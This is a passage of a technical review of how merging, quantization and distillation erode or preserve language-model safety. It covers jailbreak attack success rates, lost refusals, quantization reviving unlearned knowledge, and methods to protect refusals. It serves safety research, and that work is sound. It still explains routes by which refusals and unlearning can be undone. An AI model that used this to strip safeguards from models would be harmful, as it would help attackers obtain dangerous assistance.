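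Testing with plain requests also missed weaknesses that attacks exposed. A merged Gemma-2-9B model with added mathematics training answered 2% of plain harmful requests, but 60% when Ma and colleagues used public jailbreak templates. The original Gemma model answered 64% under the same attack, so the merge hadn't caused this weakness.

Ma and colleagues also tried to identify dangerous task vectors before merging. They compared a chat model with a version of it without refusals to find the directions in weight space associated with refusing. About 99% of the task vectors for refusal-free models lay along those directions, compared with 0.1% for mathematics. Removing that part of a refusal-free task vector before merging lowered Qwen's rate from 46% to 18%, with no loss on school mathematics problems.

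However, the check failed on a model whose makers had trained away its refusals by another method. Its task vector also had an overlap of only 0.1%, yet merging the model into Qwen raised the rate of harmful answers from 20% to 47%. A high overlap is a useful warning sign, but a low one doesn't show that a model is safe to merge, for much the same reason that a near-zero cosine doesn't.

### Merging to improve safety

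People also merge models to repair safety. Farn, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, merged a model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. In the linear case, this shrinks the task vector:

$$w = (1-\lambda)\,w_0 + \lambda\,w_1 = w_0 + \lambda\tau_1$$

They found that the merge reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the new task, without extra safety data. Weakening an update may have reduced the grader's accuracy, but it helps here because the update also damaged the model's safety.

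Another approach is to combine a specialist model with an aligned one, which Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues (2025) did by interpolating between the task vectors for domain training and alignment in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*. Their medical and financial versions of Llama 3 became substantially safer with little or no loss of specialist skill.

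Merging can also balance several alignment goals. Yang, Jin and colleagues (*Mix Data or Merge Models?*, 2025) trained separate models to be helpful, honest and harmless, then compared merging them with training one model on mixed data. They tested 12 existing merging methods and a new one, which selects and reweights parts of each update layer by layer. The new method did 2% to 5% better than mixing the data and 1% to 3% better than earlier merging methods. Merging models with different alignment goals therefore does not always cause the collapse that Choudhary and colleagues found.

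The conflict between refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones may be harder to resolve. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) reports that existing merging methods failed to resolve it. The grader and refuser merges had a similar problem. All four merges made with the full-data refuser refused many more harmless requests than the original model did. The DARE-TIES merge with the retrained refuser avoided this, but it refused adversarial requests only about as often as the original model did.

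### Is the base model a safety floor?

A chat model can also be merged with the pretrained model it came from, which never received safety training. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, made such merges to reduce the overconfidence that instruction tuning causes. They argue that the pretrained (base) model is a "Safety Floor" and that any merge of the two is "inherently at least as safe as the base model alone." They also argue that a merge adds no new risk to the public, because anyone can already download the base model.

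The averaging example shows that this doesn't hold for weights in general, since an average can score below both parents. The paper's own measurements also give some reason for doubt. For each of two model families, Hu and colleagues tested nine merges, with the chat model's share ranging from 10% to 90%:

| Model | ToxiGen (higher is safer) | WMDP (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B base | 43.2 | 56.2 |
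| Gemma merges | 43.2 to 58.2 | 57.2 to 58.8 |
| Gemma chat model | 86.4 | 56.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B base | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen merges | 57.8 to 59.3 | 60.7 to 62.5 |
| Qwen chat model | 82.8 | 58.4 |

All nine Qwen merges scored below the base on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech. On WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, 15 of the 18 merges scored higher than their base. These results contradict the statement that no merge is less safe than the base on these tests, but they don't prove that the merges are more dangerous, because the gaps are under three points and the table gives no margins of error.

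Higher WMDP scores would also fit the paper's main finding that some merges answer questions more accurately than either parent. Every Gemma merge scored higher on WMDP than both the base and the chat model. If merging can raise general knowledge scores above those of both parents, there is no clear reason it couldn't do the same for hazardous knowledge.

Neither test measures refusal, and the ToxiGen scores may provide little information about the Gemma base. The base and the first three merges all scored exactly 43.2, which suggests that they gave every statement the same label.

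The comparison also doesn't measure how useful a model is to someone with a harmful request. A base model mostly continues text and often ignores instructions. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the Gemma base scored 19.4% and the chat model 77.1%. The merge with 90% of the chat model's weights scored 76.2%, but it scored only 58.2 on ToxiGen, compared with the chat model's 86.4. A merge that follows instructions almost as well as the chat model but has lost some of the chat model's safety training could be much more helpful to an attacker than the base. A test of this would send harmful requests to the base, the merges and the chat model, and score how much real help each one gives.

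## Quantization: stable quality, lost refusals

In several small models, quantization sharply reduced refusals while the text stayed good, and people who make quantized models often check only text quality. The loss of refusals seems surprising because rounding moves a weight by at most half a grid step, as long as the weight lies within the grid's range, whereas fine-tuning and merging can move weights any distance.

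### From rounding error to behaviour

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, set the step $s$ from the largest weight in a block and the number of bits $N$:

$$s = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

If the largest weight in a block has size 0.4, four-bit storage rounds weights to values 0.05 apart, which changes each one by up to 0.025. The spacing is sixteen times smaller with eight-bit storage.

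Each output of a layer is a sum of weights times inputs, $y = \sum_j w_j x_j$, so rounding changes it by at most

$$|\hat y - y| \le \frac{s}{2}\sum_j |x_j|$$

With 4,096 inputs of size 1 and a step of 0.05, the limit on the change is about 102. But errors mostly cancel, and the typical change is only about 0.9 if they are independent and evenly spread. Even for a single layer, the limit is therefore over a hundred times the typical change, which is too loose to guarantee much about behaviour. A small error can also make the first word of an answer more probable than the first word of an apology if their probabilities were already close.

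### GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ

GGUF is the file format of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on ordinary computers. It offers a ladder of precisions with names such as Q8_0, Q5_K_M and Q2_K, where the digit is roughly the number of bits per weight. The step sizes take up space too. Q4_K_M comes to 5.00 bits per weight, according to Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*

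AWQ and GPTQ are methods for choosing the rounded values, usually at four bits. Simple rounding treats each weight separately, but the same error matters more on a weight that multiplies large inputs. AWQ rescales such weights before rounding so that they lose less precision. GPTQ rounds weights in sequence and adjusts the ones still to come to compensate for the error so far. Both aim to keep a layer's outputs close to the original on a sample of ordinary text, which means keeping the reconstruction error small:

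$$E_{\text{rec}} = \|WX - \hat W X\|_F^2$$

Here $\hat W$ holds the rounded weights and the columns of $X$ are the layer's inputs on the sample text. Minimizing $E_{\text{rec}}$ is a sensible way to keep a four-bit model fluent, but *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (Wee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) argues that nothing in this objective rewards preserving safety. For example, suppose harmful requests push a layer's inputs in a direction $u$ that ordinary text seldom uses. A large error along $u$ then adds almost nothing to $E_{\text{rec}}$, so the method can leave that error in place. The model could plausibly lose refusals this way, but none of the experiments below tests this directly.

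### Quality and refusals in 51 pairs

Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether a good quality score can replace a safety test. The study covers six models from four families in 51 model-format pairs, of which six are baselines and 45 are lower-precision copies. Every pair received the same 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts. The quality scores compared answers with reference texts and measured coherence. The safety prompts covered harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and social bias.

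Kadadekar called a copy a hidden danger if quality fell by no more than two points while refusals fell by at least ten. Nine copies fitted this definition:

| Model | Format | Change in quality (BERTScore), points | Change in refusal rate, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
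| Llama-3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine are AWQ or GPTQ copies, and the study included only 11 such copies. In two others, both made from Qwen2.5-1.5B, quality collapsed along with safety, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them.

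Refusal rates, as counted by a judge model, changed by at most 2.7 percentage points in the milder GGUF formats (Q8_0, Q6_K, Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M). The largest change was 8.2 points at Q3_K_S and 16.4 at Q2_K. One of the six Q4_K_M copies still failed the study's wider checks, so Kadadekar recommends only Q5_K_M and above as a starting point, and says even those need a safety review.

Kadadekar also correlated quality scores with safety scores in 36 ways. Every time, the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. Each correlation uses at most nine formats, so its sign could easily vary by chance if quality and safety were unrelated, but in that case quality would still be no guide to safety.

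The study is better evidence that refusals were lost than of how many were lost. It counted refusals both by matching phrases and with a judge model, and the two counts differed by 65 points for one Mistral copy. By the judge's count, the largest change in any GPTQ copy was 51 points rather than 68. A second judge, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 responses, and all nine copies stayed in the same category. No human checked the labels, no model was larger than the seven-billion-parameter class, and Kadadekar worked alone.

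A more serious doubt is whether differences in software affected the results. Kadadekar ran the GGUF copies in llama.cpp and the AWQ and GPTQ copies in two other programs. Each model had a single baseline, so some copies must have run in a different program from their baseline. If the programs wrapped the prompts differently, refusals could change for reasons unrelated to rounding. An eight-point rise in quality after compression is odd enough to justify checking this by running the unquantized model in every program.

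### Why other studies disagree

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) found no such collapse with AWQ. Their Qwen3-4B fulfilled 14.7% of 300 harmful requests before quantization, 11.0% with AWQ (11 fewer responses) and 19.0% with a simpler four-bit method (13 more). The simpler method had a larger effect on a test of willingness to deceive, raising the rate from 42.7% to 53.7%. Multiple-choice tests of bias, truthfulness and ethics showed no comparable gap between safety and general ability, so a developer who used only such tests would have missed the change.

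The smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, seemed much less safe when quantized to four bits, fulfilling 77.6% of harmful requests, up from 56.7%. But the share of incoherent, repetitive replies also rose, from 3.1% to 42%, so much of the apparent loss of safety may come from a judge counting incoherent replies as fulfilled requests.

Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) assessed 66 quantized variants of four models in *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*. They found that safety can suffer from both post-training quantization, which rounds a finished model, and quantization-aware training, which trains a model to work at low precision. Quantization-aware methods, such as QLoRA, tended to be less safe, but no method was consistently best.

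In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a partly opposite conclusion, that quantization-aware training generally preserves more safety as long as the data is harmless. Llama-2-7B-Chat answered 0.3% of harmful requests at full precision. After four-bit quantization with harmless training data, it answered 16.9% with LLM-QAT, a quantization-aware method, and 18.5% with AQLM, a post-training method that includes some fine-tuning. But it answered 42.3% with QLoRA, which they also class as quantization-aware.

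*Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) reviews this literature, calling the results for post-training quantization inconclusive and saying that quantization-aware training tends to degrade safety. It cites *Q-resafe* in support, but this does not match what Chen and colleagues wrote. Dividing the methods this way may not be useful here, because LLM-QAT, AQLM and QLoRA all train the model on new examples, so their results mix the effects of rounding and benign fine-tuning. QLoRA did almost as much damage at eight bits (41.7%) as at four, which suggests that the training mattered more than the rounding.

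*Q-resafe* reports that the AWQ-quantized Llama model gave harmful answers 42.4% of the time in a test that changes the sampling settings to draw them out. The unquantized model already did so 25.1% of the time under the same settings, so AWQ added only about 17 points.

### Same size of error, different effect

Kaya tested whether refusals depend on the size of the rounding error or on its pattern. At four bits, the results differed across the three small chat models. Llama-3.2-3B became more cautious, complying with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%. But it also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it hadn't become better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. In a test that forced each reply to begin with eight tokens of a compliant answer, Qwen2.5-3B produced harmful content 24.2% of the time, up from 18.0%.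 The increase was larger but less precisely estimated when humans labelled the replies. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change.

Let $E$ be the rounding error, so that the quantized weights are $W + E$. For the two models that changed, Kaya built versions with the error scaled up, scaled down or reversed:

$$W_a = W + aE, \qquad a \in \{-1, \tfrac12, 1, 2\}$$

Kaya also built six versions of each model with shuffled or random errors of the same size as $E$, which on average hardly changed compliance. With the real error, the change in compliance was almost proportional to $a$. Reversing the error reversed the estimated effect, although neither reversed version alone differed significantly from the original. At half strength, Llama was already 5.8 points less compliant, while the probability it gave to ordinary text had barely changed.

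Averages over random noise, such as the robustness gap of Liu and colleagues, may therefore poorly predict how a particular quantized file will behave. Kaya's results also help explain why audits disagree, since two copies of a model at the same precision can have different errors. Kaya's AWQ copy of Llama-3.2-3B behaved much like the original on jailbreak prompts, and the GPTQ copy was 5.2 points less compliant. Kadadekar found that AWQ and GPTQ copies of the same model refused 21 to 23 points less often. The difference shows that "four-bit AWQ" is too vague a description for a safety claim, though it isn't a failed replication because the prompts and software differed. The two studies agree better on Q4_K_M, which shifted neither of the two models Kaya tested it on.

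In Kaya's study, no eight-bit copy had a rate significantly different from the original's after correction for multiple tests, although individual answers often changed. With the forced openings, the judge's labels for the original and the copy differed on 3% to 10% of prompts, in both directions. A single prompt that the original refuses and the copy answers is therefore poor evidence of a general loss of safety. A developer needs to compare the original's rates with those of the exact quantized file, unless someone can certify the model's behaviour for every weight change within the rounding bound.

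### The refusal direction barely moves

Kadadekar checked whether the lost refusals were reflected in a change to the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified. In every AWQ and GPTQ copy tested, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original model's, even where refusals had fallen sharply.

This is less paradoxical than it looks. The direction is a difference between two averages, $r = \mu_{\text{harm}} - \mu_{\text{safe}}$. If quantization adds the same vector $c$ to every activation, the difference stays the same:

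$$(\mu_{\text{harm}} + c) - (\mu_{\text{safe}} + c) = r$$

The cosine is then 1, but the refusal signal on each prompt has changed by $r \cdot c$ and may be too weak to trigger a refusal. Halving the length of $r$ would also leave the cosine at 1. A high cosine shows that the model still separates harmful from harmless prompts along the same direction, but not that it still refuses the harmful ones.

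Kaya ran a better test by measuring the signal on each prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B, the real rounding error weakened the signal and the reversed error slightly strengthened it, as expected. However, another four-bit format weakened it nearly as much without making the model more compliant. Across 15 versions of Qwen, the correlation between signal and behaviour was not significant. The signal at the start of a reply is probably only part of what determines whether the model refuses, and neither measurement can replace reading the replies.

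In the 51-pair study, the replies were more informative than the activations. Copies that lost refusals also tended to lose their standard opening phrases and to start their remaining refusals in more varied ways. Kadadekar combined four such signs into a score that flagged all nine hidden dangers and one borderline case, and put 23 of the 45 copies in a low-risk group. But the score was tuned on those same copies, and nobody has shown that it works on others.

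### How rounding can undo unlearning

Quantization can undo unlearning because unlearning usually changes the weights very little. Developers use small learning rates so that removing one body of knowledge doesn't damage the rest. Coarse rounding can then erase many of these changes.

*QUAIL* (2026) explains this with a grid that starts at the smallest weight in a block. If the weights run from −0.2 to 0.6, four bits divide that range into 16 steps of 0.05. If unlearning then moves a weight from 0.500 to 0.512, both values round to 0.500 and the change disappears. With eight bits the step is about 0.003, so the two values round to 0.500 and 0.5125 and the change survives.

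Some small changes survive rounding. A weight that moves from 0.520 to 0.532 crosses the midpoint between the grid values 0.50 and 0.55, so it rounds to 0.55 instead of 0.50. If weights are spread evenly along the grid, 24% of changes of size 0.012 cross a midpoint and grow to 0.05. Rounding erases the other 76%, so the average change is still 0.012. The fact that most weights end up identical may therefore not fully explain why knowledge comes back.

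Zhang and colleagues used unlearning to remove BBC news articles from one model and the Harry Potter novels from another. When the unlearning method also tried to protect the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83% after four-bit quantization. Eight-bit quantization brought back little. AWQ and GPTQ, which the team tested on the news articles, did no better than simple rounding at preventing the knowledge from returning.

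In one example, a model that had learned the novels scored 99.8 out of 100 for reciting them. Unlearning cut the score to 13.0, about the same as for a model trained without the novels, and four-bit quantization raised it to 75.6. Zhang and colleagues report this as 89% recovery because they compare it with the 85.3 scored by a four-bit copy that never went through unlearning. Compared with the full-precision original's 99.8, the recovery is 76%.

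Quantization also reversed some of the accidental damage. In the same example, the score on related material that the model was supposed to remember rose from 33.7 to 51.3. This supports the idea that rounding moves the model back towards its state before unlearning. (These tests concern memorised text and facts about it, so the figures may not carry over to knowledge of weapons.)

Larger weight changes should survive rounding better, so Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate but updated only the parts of the network most involved in the targeted knowledge. With one unlearning method, recitation of the novels, measured after four-bit quantization, fell from 66.0 to zero. With another, the model's scores for truthfulness and factual recall also fell almost to zero, and the results depended heavily on the settings.

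### Making quantization preserve safety

If ordinary quantization loses refusals because its objective ignores safety, a developer can change the objective to prevent the loss or repair the quantized model afterwards.

*Q-resafe* repairs a quantized model by giving it and the original model the same prompts, then training it to prefer the original's answers to its own. For a four-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat made with QLoRA, this cut attack success from about 42% to 1.8% after 1.2 hours on a GPU. Chen and colleagues describe the method as changing only the weights most important for safety, but they updated 60% of the weights to get this result. When they updated 20%, attack success was still 13.9%.

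Another option is to leave the most important weights unrounded. Al Hakim and colleagues score each weight by how sensitive safety is to it, minus a multiple of how sensitive general ability is:

$$\text{score}(w_i) = I_{\text{safe}}(w_i) - \beta\, I_{\text{gen}}(w_i)$$

Each $I$ is an average squared gradient. They add a similar score for fairness, keep the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and round the rest to four. Chen and colleagues applied the same general idea to AWQ but chose the weights differently. In the test with altered sampling settings, their method lowered attack success from 42.4% to 25.0%, level with the unquantized model. Keeping some weights at 16 bits makes the file somewhat larger.

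Wee and colleagues change the objective itself. Their method adjusts the scaling of the model before rounding, so as to keep its predictions close to the chat model and away from the pretrained model that never had safety training:

$$L = L_{\text{chat}} - \alpha\, L_{\text{pretrained}}$$

Both terms are KL divergences, and the second covers only the tokens on which the two models disagree most. With weights and activations both quantized to four bits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, compared with 57.5% for the best existing method and 62.6% before quantization. SafetyBench measures how accurately a model answers questions about safety, not whether it refuses harmful requests. The Qwen3-4B results above show that one can change without the other.

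Quantization can even repair damage from an earlier step. In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Alpaca data in which up to a fifth of the examples were harmful. They then chose quantization settings that kept activations on harmless prompts close to their original values and pushed activations on harmful prompts back to the correct side of a boundary learned from the safe model. The average rate of harmful answers fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, and accuracy fell by less than a point. When the fine-tuning data was entirely harmless, the rate fell from 3.1% to 0.8%. The main results use eight-bit weights and activations, so they are weaker evidence about four-bit copies, where most of the losses described above occurred.

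## Distillation: what a student keeps of its own and its teacher's safety

A student can lose its own refusals during distillation, and it can also fail to learn its teacher's. Even a student that refuses as reliably as its teacher may lose those refusals sooner when someone fine-tunes it later.

### Harmless data in two formats

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, tested whether students keep their own refusals. They took three small chat models and distilled each from a larger model in the same family, using about 11,400 harmless instructions from Dolly. The loss gave equal weight to copying Dolly's reference answers and to matching the teacher's next-token probabilities:

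$$L = \tfrac12 L_{\text{answers}} + \tfrac12 L_{\text{teacher}}$$

The experiment varied the chat template, the special markers that show a chat model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. Some students trained on instructions in their usual template, and others on the same instructions as plain text with simple headings. All of them then received harmful requests in the chat template, from SORRY-Bench and from a similar collection called HarmBench. The table gives attack success rates:

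| Student | Test | Before | After plain-text distillation | After chat-template distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.72% | 27.36% | 30.86% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | HarmBench | 12.18% | 29.81% | 39.75% |
| Gemma-2-2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.04% | 19.18% | 51.36% |
| Gemma-2-2B | HarmBench | 11.56% | 14.25% | 19.56% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.29% | 34.93% | 40.99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | HarmBench | 17.69% | 17.81% | 30.81% |

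The chat template reduced safety more in all six comparisons, by 3.5 to 32 points. Much of this loss also occurs without a teacher. Ordinary fine-tuning on the Dolly answers in the chat template raised Gemma's rate on SORRY-Bench to 53.18% and Qwen's to 41.67%, slightly more than distillation did. The main exception is Llama on HarmBench, with a rate of 22.50% after fine-tuning and 39.75% after distillation.

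The paper's fine-tuning results on two other benchmarks need correcting before use. Several are fractions in a column of percentages, and the paper calculates the changes without converting them, so fine-tuning appears to have made Llama and Gemma safer. For example, Gemma's entry of 0.055 on JailbreakBench almost certainly means 5.5%, which is a rise of 4 points from the original 1.5%, but the paper reports a fall of 1.445. The paper also gives two different SORRY-Bench figures for Gemma after plain-text fine-tuning, 28.71% and 17.80%, so it is unclear whether adding a teacher helped or hurt in that condition.

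### The student's template or the match

Budathoki and colleagues then gave the teacher and the student different templates:

| Student's template | Teacher's template | Gemma on SORRY-Bench | Llama on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 19.18% | 29.81% |
| Plain | Chat | 16.90% | 11.44% |
| Chat | Plain | 18.33% | 13.44% |
| Chat | Chat | 51.36% | 39.75% |

Switching the teacher's template had nearly the same effect as switching the student's, so these numbers don't support their conclusion that the student's template is the main cause of the damage. Switching the Gemma student from plain text to chat lowered the rate by 0.9 points when the teacher used plain text and raised it by 34.5 points when the teacher used chat. Switching the teacher from plain text to chat lowered the rate by 2.3 points with a plain-text student and raised it by 33.0 points with a chat student.

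If each template had a fixed effect of its own, the following quantity would be zero, where $A$ is the attack success rate and the subscripts give the student's and the teacher's templates:

$$I = A_{\text{chat,chat}} - A_{\text{chat,plain}} - A_{\text{plain,chat}} + A_{\text{plain,plain}}$$

It is 35.3 points for Gemma and 44.7 for Llama. Nearly all of the damage to Gemma therefore comes from the combination, so this is a feature interaction.

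The evidence is firmer that using the chat template on both sides is harmful than that any match between the templates is. With Llama, the two matched students lost safety and the two mismatched ones didn't. But the figure for plain text on both sides looks unusual, because that student stayed at about 12.5% on HarmBench with two other versions of the distillation loss.

Students trained with mismatched templates may also have kept their refusals because they learned little. The paper gives no instruction-following scores for them, and a student that barely changed would be as safe as before. Those scores would help show whether mismatched templates protect refusals or merely obstruct training.

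Plain-text training on both sides is less protective than the first table suggests, because the damage depends on the test format. When the harmful requests were also in plain text, the plain-text Gemma student's SORRY-Bench rate was 40.99%, compared with 19.92% for the original model in the same format. Llama's rose from 35.15% to 50.61% and Qwen's from 44.92% to 57.65%. The students trained with the chat template also lost more safety on plain-text requests than on requests in that template, and Gemma's rate reached 71.51%. Testing only in the chat template can therefore miss much of the damage from either kind of training. A company that controls the template might still benefit from plain-text distillation, but users of an open-weight model choose the format themselves.

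The teachers' own safety is also uncertain. The main text describes them as standard chat models, but an appendix describes them as fine-tuned and lists an instruction-following score of 31.51 for the Gemma teacher, compared with 22.91 for the standard model. Fine-tuning the standard Gemma model in the chat template raised its SORRY-Bench rate from 12.05% to 46.36%. If the student learned from a version like this, its teacher had already stopped refusing many harmful requests.

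### Learning refusals from a safe teacher

Distilling the refusals themselves might seem safer than distilling on unrelated tasks. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* tested this with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. The researchers collected its responses to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three chat models on them. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, to which o1-mini itself gave unsafe answers only 3.1% of the time:

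| Student | Unsafe answers before | After training on all responses | After training on simple refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |

Training on all of the responses made Gemma much less safe and Qwen slightly less safe, and both changes appeared consistently across repeated training runs. Llama also became less safe, but the change was not statistically significant. Among larger models, safety worsened by 6.8 points for Gemma-3-12B, 8.4 for Llama-2-13B, and less than one for Qwen3-14B.

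The most likely cause is the kind of answer o1-mini gave. Another model classified a third of o1-mini's responses as "boundary" cases, such as careful discussions of controversial history or role-play that stayed within limits. A weaker student may learn to engage with such prompts without learning where to stop. Training only on simple refusals made Llama and Qwen safer than before training and reduced Gemma's loss of safety.

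General forgetting explains these results less well. All three students got worse at school mathematics, and they lost about as much after training on simple refusals, even though two of them became safer. However, the set of simple refusals was smaller, which may have limited the damage. A mathematics test also wouldn't show whether the students had started refusing harmless requests.

### On-policy and off-policy distillation

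In the o1-mini study, the teacher wrote all the training text. This is off-policy distillation. In on-policy distillation the student writes the responses, and the teacher supplies its own next-token probabilities at each position. When the teacher's probabilities are available, both fit one formula, in which $\rho$ is the model that writes the response $y$ and $D$ measures the gap between the two models' predictions:

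$$L(v) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\rho(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t}),\ p_v(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

Off-policy distillation sets $\rho = p_{\text{teacher}}$, and on-policy distillation sets $\rho = p_v$.

The choice between training on the teacher's responses (off-policy) and the student's own (on-policy) could matter for safety because a safe teacher rarely starts a harmful answer. Suppose that, on harmful prompts, the teacher begins to comply once in 1,000 responses and the student once in five. In 10,000 responses, off-policy training would include about 10 compliant openings and on-policy training about 2,000 at first, so only the on-policy student would get much training in stopping after a bad start.

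### Whether durability transfers

Two students can pass the same safety test, but only one may still pass it after further training. In the notation used earlier, $P(w_1)$ and $P(w_2)$ may both be true while only one of $P(T(w_1))$ and $P(T(w_2))$ is. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, with SafeLM-1.7B as the teacher and SmolLM2-1.7B as the student. SafeLM's developers had built safety into pretraining by rewriting unsafe web pages as safer text, refusals and educational articles. SmolLM2 has the same design but ordinary pretraining.

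Shang and colleagues distilled several versions of the student and gave all the models similar instruction and safety training. They then fine-tuned each one on school mathematics and compared its attack success, averaged over four benchmarks, before and after:

| Model | Before mathematics | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM itself | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| Student without distillation | 2.58% | 14.16% |
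| Student of an ordinary safety-trained teacher, on-policy | 1.78% | 15.82% |
| Student of SafeLM, off-policy | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student of SafeLM, on-policy | 0.16% | 5.16% |

Before fine-tuning on mathematics, all three distilled students looked safe. Afterwards, two of them were slightly less safe than the student without distillation, and only the on-policy student of SafeLM was much safer. A developer who tested them only before fine-tuning would have had little reason to choose one over another.

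SafeLM may be safe partly because it is not very capable, since it scores 26.6% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Low capability is a poor explanation for the safety of its on-policy student, which scores 48.4%, about the same as the other students.

The experiment doesn't establish that on-policy text caused the difference, because the loss changed too. The off-policy students minimised forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_v)$, which mainly penalises a student for giving low probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. The on-policy students minimised reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(p_v\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}})$, which mainly penalises a student for giving high probability to tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. Reverse KL might suppress harmful words more strongly regardless of where the text comes from.

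Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separately varied who wrote the training text, the direction of the KL divergence and the learning rate. They distilled reasoning skills and measured how much students forgot on seven unrelated benchmarks, but did not test safety. At the lower learning rate, the average score changed by at most 1.3 points, and at a rate five times higher it fell by 11 to 14 points. Who wrote the text made little difference to forgetting, but reverse KL worked better with text written by the student, so the combination that Shang and colleagues used may matter more than either part. Text written by the student also helped with harder versions of an arithmetic task, though this advantage did not reliably last through further training that rewarded correct answers.

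Some direct evidence suggests that on-policy training helps with safety. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that this method led to less harmfulness, over-refusal and loss of reasoning ability than imitating complete answers. But the comparison also changed the kind of supervision, from whole answers to token probabilities. Training SafeLM's students with all four combinations of text source (student or teacher) and KL direction (forward or reverse) would test the effect of on-policy training more directly.

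The durability transferred less well to other model families. Llama models split text into different tokens from SafeLM, so Shang and colleagues first matched groups of tokens that covered the same words. After mathematics training, attack success was 11.6% for a 3-billion-parameter Llama student, compared with 18.7% for the same model without distillation. For an 8-billion-parameter student, it was 11.9% with distillation and 16.7% without.

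Unsafe data also removed the advantage. In a separate test of the SmolLM2 student, Shang and colleagues replaced part of the mathematics data with unsafe answers. With no unsafe examples, attacks succeeded 21.4% of the time against the on-policy student and 38.4% against the student without distillation. At 10% unsafe examples, the rates were 51.0% and 57.4%, and at 20% the gap was gone. SafeLM's rate was still 23.2%, so its student had inherited only part of its resistance.

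### Knowledge that a fresh student does not inherit

A student may also fail to inherit something the developer wants removed. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They trained two students to match the English-only model's outputs on text in both languages, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights.

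Both students matched the English-only model's outputs almost perfectly. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that started from the bilingual weights quickly regained the language, while the one that started from random weights learned it about as slowly as the English-only model did. A similar experiment with arithmetic, where multiplication and division were the unwanted skills, gave the same pattern.

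This is strong evidence that a model's outputs don't show everything it could quickly relearn. The bilingual weights still held something useful for Korean after the model had stopped showing Korean ability. A student that starts with random weights can learn only from the teacher's outputs, which contained little Korean ability to copy, although some traits can pass through outputs that seem unrelated to them.

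No developer has a perfect English-only model to copy, so Lee and colleagues also used teachers that had gone through ordinary unlearning. Fresh students distilled from these teachers relearned the unwanted skills much more slowly than the teachers did, and sometimes about as slowly as a model trained without the unwanted data. The benefit was smaller when the teacher's unlearning had been poor.

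Training a student from scratch is expensive. A cheaper method, called UNDO, damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs them by distillation:

$$w_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,w_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to erase, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise. A larger $\alpha$ slows relearning but makes the repair take longer. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data did, while using 60% to 80% as much computation.

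The results on hazardous knowledge are less impressive. With Gemma-2-2B, UNDO slowed the relearning of biological and computer-security material from WMDP but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88 points, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled for too short a time, since they used only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining.

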